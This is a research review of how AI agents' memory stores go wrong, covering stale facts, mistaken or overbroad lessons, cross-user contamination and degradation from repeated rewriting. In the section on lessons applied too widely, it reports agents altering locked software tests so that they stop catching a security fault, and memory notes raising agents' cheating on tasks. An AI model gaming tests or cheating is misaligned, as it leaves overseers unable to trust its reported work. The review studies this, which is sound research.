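Outdated notes harm an agent when it believes them. If it recognises that a note is outdated, it loses only the time it takes to read it. Both the search that picks the notes and the model that reads them affect how often the agent believes an outdated one.

### Why a search returns the old fact with the new one

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, imagines a store with two notes about a service. The earlier note gives the service's port as 8000, and the later one gives it as 8080. Similarity search compares texts by topic, so a question about the port matches both notes equally well.

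Software can't reliably detect that a new note contradicts an old one by measuring how similar they are, because changing one number often alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. Yadav scored 98 pairs of statements for similarity, and contradictions were on average slightly closer to the original (0.812, where 1 is the maximum) than rephrasings were (0.800). The sample is small, and Yadav's company sells a product meant to solve this problem. But Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, found the same weakness using 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. When asked for the current value, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

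An agent can then go wrong in three ways, and better search can fix only the first. First, at the online shop, the search may miss the July note about "make test-all", so the agent runs half the tests without knowing it. Second, the search may return both notes and the agent may follow the one from March. Third, the agent may accept the correction but miss what follows from it. A release checklist from April, for example, may still allow a release as soon as "make test" passes, because nobody updated it.

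### Having the update and not using it

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use an update they have already been given. Its benchmark consists of numbered statements in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one, and the prompt explained this rule. One early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the right answer is Kyd.

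For each of 74 questions with a conflict like this, the researchers wrote two prompts of four statements. The first contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. The second replaced one of the unrelated statements with the obsolete one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered every question correctly with the first prompt but only 44.6% with the second. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases across both models where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the obsolete value.

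Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the benchmark's 100 questions fell from 45% to 32% when the search returned 512 tokens instead of 64, although the results always included the newest statement. The obsolete statements were already there at 64 tokens, so the extra text did not introduce the conflicts, but it seems to have made them harder to resolve.

The obsolete answers were often true in the real world, as Beaumarchais's authorship is, so the models may have drawn them from training rather than from the old statement. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Something similar could happen at the shop, since "make test" is a common command for running all of a project's tests.

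Murshed's experiment largely avoids this problem, because the two models tested knew few of the answers without a store (9% and 24%). Murshed compared two stores. For each question, both ranked the same statement first, and it was nearly always the right one. One store had dropped the old versions, while the other still returned them lower in the results. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly with the first store and 32.7% with the second. GLM-4.6, from another developer, scored 97.9% and 68.4%.

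Adding the year to each statement almost removed the difference between the two stores. Qwen2.5-14B then scored 98.3% with both, and GLM-4.6's gap shrank to 1.5 points. A reliable date in the prompt can therefore help nearly as much as deleting the old version. The statement numbers did not help Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, perhaps because it is smaller and its training favoured the old answers.

### Missing what follows from an update

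*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one invalid without openly contradicting it. In some, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the agent has to work out a consequence, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The remarks appear in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

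Each scenario has three test questions, 1,200 in all. A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. A false-premise question assumes the user does and requests a bicycle maintenance plan, so the agent has to object. The third asks for this week's commute plan without mentioning the bicycle or the injury, so the agent has to apply the update unprompted. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for remarks about the same thing, and the second is for updates whose consequences the agent has to work out.

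| | Direct question | False premise | Unprompted use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, usually identified a fact as out of date when asked, but it rarely flagged the error when a request assumed the old fact. An agent working through the shop's release checklist is in much the same position, because it is told to carry out the steps without being asked whether they are still right.

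Chao and colleagues also examined how LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, handled updates. For direct and false-premise questions, it retrieved the update 77.5% of the time. Even when it did, it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise ones. The problem began when the update arrived. LightMem found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing a change.

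CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, makes this decision when new information arrives. A model checks existing entries on the same subject and on subjects the change might affect. After an injury, for example, it checks the user's routines. It then keeps, retires or replaces each entry, or marks the current state as unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's score without CUPMem. But Gemini was still much better at using an update unprompted, so correcting the stored memories does not ensure that an agent uses the corrections when it plans.

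CUPMem relies on a fixed list of areas of a person's life, and its designers also designed the test. A software shop would need a different list, showing for example that the release checklist depends on the test command. Existing systems seem to handle such dependencies badly. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark where memory systems scored 3% on whether an update reaches the entries that depend on it.

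### When a store is worse than none

Stale entries can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory at all. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that does 160 tasks and remembers which tool worked for each kind. During one stretch of 40 tasks, the right tool changes without warning. In that stretch, an agent with no memory succeeded 31% of the time. An agent that kept every entry succeeded 21% of the time, as did one that used last-write-wins, where a new entry replaces the old one on the same subject. An agent using the paper's own method, also called TEPA, which retires contradicted entries, succeeded 95% of the time.

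Last-write-wins failed because, in this test, the agent saved only its successes. An agent that follows a stale entry fails, so it saves nothing and the stale entry stays. When Zhou and colleagues supplied the new facts directly in another test, last-write-wins matched TEPA at 89%. The 21% result is therefore stronger evidence against storing only what worked than against overwriting in general.

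TEPA counts the outcomes that support an entry, *s*, and those that contradict it, *f*, and estimates the entry's reliability as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry when its score falls below 0.3. Under this rule alone, an entry with 20 past successes could then fail 48 times without being retired, so TEPA also retires entries whose recent success rate falls below 34%. Retired entries go into an archive and can return if the evidence changes again.

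Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when a store does more harm than good. Let *q* be the chance that a stale entry reaches the agent, *η* the chance that the agent follows it, and *b* the benefit from entries that are still current. The store is worse than none when

qη > b

If a stale entry reaches the agent on half its tasks and the agent follows it half the time, the memory store has to add 25 percentage points to the agent's success rate elsewhere to break even.

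Simple programs made the decisions in the simulation. A language model that kept failing might stop trusting the note, so the 21% applies to an agent that never doubts its memory. In another test, users' preferences changed, and the current session contained enough information for an agent to do well without stored memory. A version of TEPA that tries out entries before relying on them removed the harm from old entries by retiring them, but its overall score of 91% was no better than having no memory.

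TEPA also needs failures that the agent can see. At the shop, "make test" still reports success after June, so every run would count in favour of the stale note. *Many Steps into One* (2026) found a related problem when agents save a chain of reasoning as a shortcut and the facts behind it later change. Rules that used counts to decide when to retire a shortcut let through 7 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the paper's own method.

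### How existing memory systems compare

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly available memory systems on the simulated histories of 12 users, each with about 52 chat sessions. Some questions were about facts that had changed. Others were about facts that a later remark falsely contradicted, such as by giving the same user a second birthplace. The rest were about preferences that depend on circumstances, like coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The table gives the share of correct answers.

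| System | Fact changed | Later remark false | Depends on circumstances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% | 55% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% | 49% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% | 36% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% | 36% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% | 28% |

No system answered more than half the questions about changed facts correctly. LangMem did best on those but was among the worst at ignoring a false remark, as one would expect from a system that readily accepts updates. Its top three results included the right entry for 78% of the questions about changes, so it often found the right entry but failed to use it. For most of the other systems, the more common problem was not finding the entry.

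One co-author works at MemTensor, which makes MemOS, the system that came first. The questions about false remarks are also debatable. A birthplace can't change, so a second, conflicting one is not an update, but a system could reasonably treat either remark as the mistake.

Murshed's tests show that a system can detect a change and still return the old fact. Graphiti, another open memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search ignored the marks. Its top result was current for 35% of questions, compared with 83% when Murshed made the search take the marks into account.

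### Three simple rules on one example

The shop's notes about testing show where the obvious remedies fail. The March note said that "make test" runs everything, which was true until someone moved half the tests in June. The July note corrected it, but in August another agent read an old setup guide and recorded the original claim again.

Keeping the newest entry would have worked in July, and it can work very well when entries carry reliable version numbers. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), GPT-4o listed the candidate facts and a separate step applied this rule to choose between them. This method was 93% accurate on questions about single facts but only 41% accurate on questions that linked several.

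A memory that replaces old values with new ones can bring back an outdated fact if it rereads the old statement. Yadav's *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested this with 130 changes taken from real software fixes. The memory answered 98.5% of questions correctly at first, but only 10.8% after it reread the old statements. Blocking it from restoring any value it had already replaced brought accuracy back to 97.7%.

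But suppose the team undoes the June change in September, so that "make test" once again runs everything. The safeguard would now reject a true entry. In both cases the store receives the old value, then the new one, then the old one again, but the right answers differ. Yadav proves that no fixed rule based only on the values and their order can be right in both cases. The store also needs provenance, in this case whether the entry came from an old guide or from a change to the code. Order helps even less when two agents write conflicting entries at the same moment.

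Moving the newest version of a fact to the top of the search results, without removing the older ones, can also make an agent less accurate. In Murshed's test, this raised the share of questions whose top result was a current fact from 46% to 93%, but Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. When Murshed showed the model the results in reverse order, the newest-first search did better than the ordinary one.

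Expiry by age fails differently. If the shop deletes notes after six months, the March note misleads agents from June until September, and the correct July note disappears in January. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) improves on this by giving each kind of fact its own shelf life, so that a patient's genetic test result lasts much longer than a record of current treatment. It weights entries by

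freshness = e^(−(age/τ)^κ)

where *τ* is the shelf life and *κ* controls how sharply the weight falls. With a shelf life of 180 days and *κ* = 1, a 90-day-old note about the test command has a weight of 0.61, whether or not someone moved the tests yesterday. Age can suggest which notes to check during a scheduled clean-up, but it can't show which ones are wrong.

A third option is a fixed order of priorities. *LatticeMind* (2026) prefers the entry with stronger evidence, then the newer one, and uses a model to judge only if neither settles it. Which entry it prefers depends on what counts as evidence. Counting successful runs favors the March note, because "make test" still reports success, while counting official status may favor the outdated setup guide over an agent's own discovery.

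Rules for handling conflicting facts can work better if they leave some conflicts unresolved. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared a fixed procedure with last-write-wins on three benchmarks. On two of them, the procedure cut the rate of wrong overwrites by 67.8% and 45.3%, but it decided fewer cases. *MoM* includes a test in which two reports place an object in different locations and nothing indicates which is right. Its method stored both as disputed until later evidence showed which was correct, then gave the right answer 97.9% of the time, but every agent that needs the answer before then has to investigate or wait. Some disputes have no single right answer, and *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found that the models it tested were weakest at asking for clarification.

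To retire the right entry, a system also has to recognise that two entries are about the same thing. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), a store that labelled each fact with its subject put no outdated values into 1,200 prompts, while one that didn't use the labels put them into 70.3%. But labelling is harder when the wording varies. Murshed tested a store that matched subjects by their full names, and its top result was current for 97% of questions. This fell to 17% when later entries used short forms, such as a surname alone. Matching similar spellings in both the entries and the questions raised it to 83%.

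Many software changes don't simply replace one value with another. In Yadav's work on returning facts, an automatic process could reduce only 130 of 707 software fixes to a clean replacement. For the rest, it may be better to discard the note and read the code. In 40 artificial cases where the code's behaviour had changed, a model with only an outdated summary got every question wrong, but with the current code it got 97.5% right. An agent at the shop can settle the dispute about "make test" by opening the build file, but it can't check a fact such as an unpublished limit at the payment company this way, because there is no source it can open.

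### A test that would settle the matter

Many of these experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and stale notes may harm leading models less. *STALE* and *MemConflict* both concern personal assistants, and most of the tests gave the agent no way to check a doubtful note against its source. Sharing memory could increase the harm, however. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) points out that other conflict tests give one system all the evidence, whereas separate agents must each find and report their part before any of them can notice a contradiction. Margalit and colleagues have a test suite for a live shared memory that checks whether contradictions persist and how long updates take to reach readers, but it doesn't show whether agents do better work with that memory.

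A more decisive experiment would give thirty instances of a leading model tasks from a real project's history under four conditions: no memory store, a store that keeps everything, one that retires entries automatically, and one from which people who know the history have removed every stale entry. The history should include both old documents that agents reread and changes that developers later undid. Researchers would measure gain and regression on tasks that depend on changed facts, with and without letting agents check the source. The difference between the store that keeps everything and the one that people cleaned would show how much stale facts hurt performance, and the automatic store would show how much of that loss a system can avoid without human help. If keeping everything caused no more regression than rerunning the agents without memory, stale facts would be mostly a nuisance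 to capable agents. If regression stayed high even when agents could check the source, the argument that decay limits what agents can learn together would be much stronger.

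## Wrong lessons and lessons applied too widely

Many lessons are wrong from the start because the model writing them has to guess why a run succeeded or failed.

### What a success label leaves out

When an agent completes a task in ten actions, each action either mattered or didn't. That leaves 1,024 possible explanations, and knowing that the agent succeeded rules out very few of them. *TrajEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that took ten actions to put a clean knife on a side table in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Replaying the run with one action left out at a time showed that the first four, spent searching two unrelated drawers, were unnecessary and the other six were essential. A model reading only the original record could easily have concluded that it should search the drawers first.

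This check doesn't work on failed runs, and it needs an environment that researchers can reset. The online shop, for example, can't release the same version ten times to find out whether switching off the cache made a difference.

Labeling a whole run as a success or failure can also hide harmful steps and discredit useful ones. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that an agent may make a wrong edit, repair it later and succeed, so the wrong edit is credited along with the repair. Inspecting the code first is usually sensible, but agents do it in failed runs too, which can make it look useless. Asking the model to grade its own steps does not reliably solve this. In *AgentBrew* (2026), which trains agents on records of past tool use, weighting actions by the model's own grades gave worse results in the note-taking program Notion than weighting them all equally.

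In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed by hand the lessons agents had drawn from failed runs. Nobody told the models writing the lessons that the runs had failed. Depending on the model, the method and the task, 25% to 53% of the memory updates identified the wrong cause, and 20% to 35% dropped a condition or overstated how certain the lesson was. For example, advice to go back before starting a new search became advice always to go back from a results page. GPT-5.6 Sol generally made fewer such mistakes than the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, but still identified the wrong cause in 25% to 39% of updates. Error rates should be lower when agents also learn from successful runs or are told how each run ended.

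The researchers then kept only the lessons they had verified as correct. These lessons helped agents when they retried the tasks the lessons came from, but in four of five set-ups the agents did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. This suggests that a correct lesson can be useful only for the task that produced it, which weakens the case that agents will keep improving by pooling their experience.

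### How errors spread from record to record

An agent can avoid writing lessons by storing finished tasks whole and using them as examples, but Xiong and colleagues' agents tended to repeat similar records, mistakes included. The final version of the study, published in 2026, compares judges of different quality deciding which records to keep. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese study group, gives the success rates, which differ somewhat from those in the 2025 preprint:

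| What the agent stores | Predicting numbers | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its initial, correct examples | 68% | 17% | 40% | 72% |
| Everything it does | 55% | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| What a weak judge accepts | 63% | 26% | 37% | 74% |
| What a better judge accepts | 66% | 32% | 40% | 69% |
| What a specially trained judge accepts | 67% | 35% | 47% | 80% |
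| What a comparison with the right answer accepts | 71% | 39% | 51% | 85% |

In the number task, the agent predicts the output of a hidden formula, and the researchers simulated the judges by accepting larger or smaller errors. In the other three tasks, the judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-4.1-mini trained on 300 results marked right or wrong. Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new on all four tasks. A more capable judge was not always better, but the trained one came fairly close to the answer key. A few hundred checked results may therefore improve a store more than a stronger model not trained on the task.

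Xiong and colleagues gave a second driving agent the same retrieved examples, but with the correct results substituted, to separate the effect of errors from the effect of a larger store. The second agent did better immediately. Its lead grew over time when the original agent stored everything or relied on a weak judge, which is consistent with errors causing further errors. When the original agent stored only results close to the right answer, the lead shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the original agent had overtaken the second. The correct results were routes taken by human drivers, which were not necessarily the best ones, so some of the agent's own routes may have been better examples.

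Deleting records afterwards is another way to contain errors. Xiong and colleagues argue that results on later tasks provide free quality labels for the records the agent used. Suppose an agent has used a record on *m* tasks, with results *u₁* to *uₘ*. The store deletes the record once *m* exceeds a minimum number and

(u₁ + … + uₘ) / m ≤ β

where *β* is the lowest acceptable average. In the preprint, with the right answers available to score both new records and later tasks, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks, and driving improved slightly. With a language model doing the scoring, the same rule lowered the success rate in driving from 37.0% to 34.0% and accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes condemned good records. The labels are free only if something else already shows whether the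 later tasks went well.

They also bring back the credit problem. The hospital agent reads four records at a time, and a failure counts against all four. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), which scores its entries in a similar way, acknowledges that the average result when an entry is present doesn't show what the entry contributed.

### When a lesson turns a success into a failure

Lee and colleagues looked directly for failures caused by memory. They tested an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in text games and on tasks that use tools, such as sending payments and serving customers. They collected 355 failures, across five memory methods, on tasks the agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failure with a successful run, found where the two diverged, and judged whether a memory entry explained the difference.

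| Cause of the failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The entry was wrong | 70 | 20% |
| The entry was sound but did not cover this task | 41 | 12% |
| The agent misread or stretched a sound entry | 45 | 13% |
| The agent followed a sound entry and missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to any entry | 171 | 48% |

So 52% of the failures traced to an entry that the agent had followed, and 20% to a plainly wrong one.

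In the ALFWorld simulation, looking at an object under a desk lamp means holding the object while the lamp is on. A memory method called ExpeL had written a wrong rule, based on several successful runs, that such a task ends once the lamp is lit and the object is next to it, whether on the desk or in the agent's hand. An agent following this rule was asked to look at a vase under a lamp. It turned on the lamp beside the vase, declared the task finished, and failed.

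One of the runs behind the rule contradicts it. The lamp had been on since the fourth turn, with a pencil next to it, but nothing happened until the agent picked up the pencil on the eighth. The run was labeled correctly and its record contained this decisive detail, but the rule omitted it, so an agent that sees only the rule cannot discover the mistake.

Some other cases are less clearly harmful. In one, a friend texted the agent's user, asking them to order something and request the money for it. The agent did both, then followed a memory entry about answering text messages and sent the friend a confirmation. The agent failed the test because no changes to the phone's records were allowed, though many people would have appreciated the message.

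The kind of mistake depends on how a method writes its entries. Wrong entries caused 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of AWM's 68. AWM, which extracts step-by-step procedures from successful runs, more often failed because agents used its entries on the wrong task or misread them (24 cases).

### Linking each lesson to its source run

Lee and colleagues propose a memory system, WikiTrace, that keeps each lesson with its evidence. A model reads each finished run and writes a summary of why it succeeded or failed, plus up to three lessons that each state when they apply. Every lesson links to the summary and the full record of the run. An agent starts a new task with all the lessons in its prompt. It has instructions to open the source if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another, or came from a failed run, or if an action fails.

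| | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% when rerun |
| The same lessons without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

ExpeL, AWM and a third existing method averaged between 80.3 and 81.7. Compared with the unlinked lessons, WikiTrace cut failures caused by wrong or out-of-scope entries from 26 to 13 and cost about 17% more per task. In 43% of the runs where the agent opened a source, doing so changed its plan. WikiTrace's advantage over unlinked lessons was 10.4 points when the agent opened a source because something had gone wrong or a lesson looked doubtful, and 3.7 points otherwise.

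The links may not explain all of the improvement, because WikiTrace's agents were also told to check lessons. Even in runs where they opened no sources, they did better than agents with unlinked lessons and reported using fewer lessons. Part of the improvement might therefore come from simply telling an agent that its lessons may be wrong.

Finding lessons was also easy in WikiTrace because they all fit into the prompt. Each benchmark supplied at most 54 past runs, and so at most 162 lessons. With thousands of lessons, a system would have to select which ones to show, and the agent couldn't check the sources of those left out.

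These results also qualify Zhao and colleagues' finding about failed runs. On two of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks, lessons from failures alone helped more than lessons from successes alone, although without links they also caused the most regression. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the models writing lessons knew how each run had ended, and the past tasks were not chosen because the agent always failed them. The method also matters, since ReasoningBank, one of the systems Zhao and colleagues tested, added little in Lee and colleagues' comparison too.

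### Failures that would have happened anyway

The agent with no memory has the highest regression in the table. This reflects run-to-run variation, which the extra no-memory runs are meant to measure. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will succeed in at least two of three runs on about 97% of tasks, and will still fail a tenth of those on its next attempt.

The 6.5% regression rate with unlinked lessons is about three percentage points lower than the rate from rerunning the agent, so on balance the lessons made the agent more dependable, even on tasks it could usually do alone. Without the reruns for comparison, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the lessons did harm overall.

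A store that prevents ten slips and causes five failures looks beneficial in the overall figure, even though some of its lessons do harm. The 355 cases suggest that some lessons do cause failures. But these cases were selected from failures, so the 52% is not the chance that a lesson misleads an agent. A judge's link between an entry and a failure also doesn't prove that the agent would have succeeded without the entry. Rerunning those tasks several times with only the suspect entry removed would give better evidence.

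### Sound lessons in the wrong place

An agent can apply a lesson too widely because the memory entry omits the conditions under which the lesson holds, or because the agent overgeneralizes from a carefully worded entry. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested both errors on leading models.

In one experiment, agents spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests. The code was correct and locked, so changing the tests was the right repair. The agents kept a note, which often amounted to a rule to update the test when it disagrees with the code. They then met 50 cases where the test was right and the locked code had a fault, such as giving an unknown user administrator powers. In 82% of runs with its note, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. It did so in 3% of runs without memory and in under 1% with the full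 record of the earlier sessions.

However, full records still raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 11% to 45%, so keeping the evidence reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. More capable models don't reliably avoid it either. On a separate set of tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, such notes raised the cheating rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%, while the rate of the stronger Claude Fable 5 barely changed, from 18% to 19%. The researchers designed the later tasks to fall outside the notes' proper scope and gave agents the notes automatically, so these rates don't show how often agents would meet such a mismatch in real work.

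Detailed procedures pose a similar risk because agents can follow them word for word. *STRATA* (2026) reports a memory system that retrieved a procedure whose goal sounded similar to the current one but was its opposite. The agent followed it and scored −100 on a type of task it could solve without memory. Advice about checking one's work can also mislead agents. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents sometimes followed remembered checks, became confident, and missed what the task required. Repeated rewriting can make lessons even broader. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a lesson that recommended heat sources for changing a substance's state, with no exception for freezing.

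### One user's rule becomes everyone's

In a shared store, an entry can be right for the person who prompted it and wrong for the next reader. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this unintentional cross-user contamination and distinguish three types:

- Semantic contamination changes what a request means. One user asks the agent to treat "last year" as the past 12 months, and another who means the calendar year gets the wrong figures.
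- Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes data. One user wants hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and the next, who needs a count, receives "nonzero" instead of 1.
- Procedural contamination changes the method. One user agrees that messages containing links are probably automated and should be left out, and the agent later leaves them out when ranking another user's colleagues by number of messages.

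Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks that GPT-4o had solved without them. The first two databases below contain hospital records, which the agent queries by writing code and reusing code from earlier answers. In the simulated Slack workspace, the agent sees all earlier conversations. The figures are the shares of later runs that the convention changed.

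| | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall | Overall after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% | 69% | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| eICU | 89% | 67% | 64% | 71% | 33% |
| Slack | 83% | 20% | 67% | 57% | 6% |

The last column shows the results when a model rewrote each interaction before storing it, removing personal preferences and conventions, and stored nothing if it couldn't separate them from the rest. This worked well for conversations. In the hospital databases, the model removed the explanation of a convention but left the code that implemented it, and later agents copied that code. Procedural contamination in MIMIC-III fell only from 44% to 41%, because a method shapes a whole program and can't be removed by deleting a single line.

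The conventions were chosen to cause trouble, and the later tasks were chosen to resemble them, so a real store would have much lower rates. Chance variation between runs may also account for some of the changes, perhaps including the 6% that remained in Slack, but it can't plausibly account for most of the 57% to 71%.

The errors are also hard to notice. In eICU, nearly all were confident wrong answers, not crashes or refusals. A link to the source would show that "zero or nonzero" was one user's request, but an agent has little reason to open the link when its query runs smoothly. A success label on the source run doesn't help either, because the run did succeed for the user who made the request. The store needs to record whose convention it was and which tasks the convention covered.

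### Measuring harm in a working store

These experiments can't show how often lessons mislead agents in a real company, because the researchers chose the tasks, the conventions or the failures. A company could measure this by withholding entries at random. Each time a search selected an entry, the system would show it to the agent half the time, deciding separately for each entry. The company could then compare results with and without each entry, which would help show how much each one contributed when agents read several together. People would have to check a sample of the finished work with the users who requested it, because an agent that has adopted the wrong convention will usually report success.

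The test needs many runs for each lesson. Reliably detecting that a lesson lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 85% takes about 680 runs with the lesson and 680 without. If a company's agents do 300 tasks a day and the lesson comes up in 5% of them, the test takes three months, by which time the lesson may be out of date. A fleet in which the lesson comes up 1,000 times a day would need less than two days.

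Rarely used lessons could never be judged individually, but the company could test them in groups. The most informative test would compare entries from the same user's earlier work with entries from other users' work. If only other users' entries caused extra failures, the problem would be that lessons were shared without a record of where they apply. Agents could then keep learning from their own users' work while the company restricted what they shared with each other.

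## What happens when models keep rewriting the store

A store that keeps every lesson separately soon fills with near-copies. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) collected 290 lessons from 147 runs on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for email, payments and shopping. Many repeated each other because agents on different tasks kept discovering the same things, such as that a long list arrives one page at a time.

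Consolidation merges such lessons and keeps the store short enough to fit in a prompt. The general rules it produces may also help with tasks unlike any an agent has recorded. Anthropic offers a version of consolidation, called "dreaming", for its managed agents.

Many systems consolidate after every task or small batch, so the model writes each new version of the store from the version it wrote before. Zhang and colleagues followed this process over hundreds of updates.

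### Worse results from correct solutions

Zhang and colleagues' cleanest experiment uses puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of colored grids. The model sees pairs of grids, before and after a hidden change, and writes a program that makes the same change to new grids. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it update its lessons as it went through the set. After ten passes, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons once, from all the solutions together, it still solved 18.

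The solutions in the records were correct, so mistakes in them can't explain the fall. Chance may explain part of it, since the researchers chose puzzles that the model had just solved and its results vary from run to run. Over ten repetitions, accuracy averaged 56% with repeated updating and 70% with a single consolidation, a gap of 14 points, down from 42.

A larger test with a better baseline used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time unaided. The model averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of memory updates and 38.5% after ten.

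Average accuracy changed little after the first pass, but results on individual puzzles changed a lot. With those lessons, the model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. If it had an even chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand times, so the lessons must have made most of these puzzles harder. To reach the 55.1% average, the model must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. At first, the gains and regressions nearly cancelled out. After ten passes, the model never solved 13 of the puzzles and its accuracy on the rest had dropped to about 64%, so most of the gains were gone but the regressions remained.

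Other tasks showed a similar rise and fall. In WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, AWM scored 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples, but with lessons from 128 it only matched its no-memory score of 0.20. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, scores rose for about 20 updates but had fallen below the no-memory level by the hundredth.

For ALFWorld's household tasks, the researchers started with ten good lessons written by GPT-5.4 and let a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, keep updating them. An agent running on Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original lessons, 22 after 200 updates, and 19 without memory. Two smaller agents first improved to 35 tasks each, then fell to 15 and 16, the level they would have reached without lessons.

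### How the lessons go wrong

Sometimes the model merges cases that have little in common. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles of six different types ten times and ended with a single lesson, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. A later puzzle only required erasing every object of one color. The model solved all ten test grids without the lesson, but when it had the lesson, it looked for a frame and returned an empty grid.

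GPT-5.4 can tell the six types apart if it sees enough puzzles. When the researchers let it keep whole records and decide when to merge them, it held examples of all six only after seeing 568 puzzles. A system that forces a merge after every few tasks starts merging long before that.

Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, the early store mentioned the desk lamp for tasks that involve examining an object under it. After 200 updates, 21 of the 38 entries included an instruction to always light the target with the lamp while planning and fetching, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. The store had also lost the useful advice that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a model that judged the entries found about five times as many overgeneralised lessons in a store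 rewritten across all the tasks as in separate notes on each task.

The opposite problem appears when a model sees only one kind of task for a long time. Its lessons start to describe the specific examples rather than the general method. In the puzzle tests, agents still solved exact repeats but failed simple variations. A household lesson was similarly narrow. It covered tasks where the agent heats an object and puts it somewhere, but its last step was to put the mug in the cabinet. Other tasks of that type end at a countertop or a shelf.

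A single bad entry can cause much of the damage. One of the eight procedures in an AWM store for WebShop was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, with no rule for when to stop. Zhang and colleagues removed only that procedure and tested the agents again. Perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50 with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 18 to 23 with GPT-5-mini. Each figure comes from one run, but the agents also turned pages less than half as often, which supports the explanation that the procedure was hurting their performance.

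### Which part of an update does the harm

To find out, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. They gave it correct solutions to new puzzles one at a time and measured its accuracy after 400 updates.

| What the model does at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keeps no memory | 38.6% |
| Rewrites its lessons freely | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons without changing old ones | 50.0% |
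| Adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps every solution as it is | 76.6% |

A model that neither sees nor changes its old lessons cannot corrupt them, but it still did worse than one that kept the solutions. So some information is lost when a model first turns a solution into a lesson. Seeing old lessons seems to do further harm because their mistakes influence new ones, and deleting entries helped.

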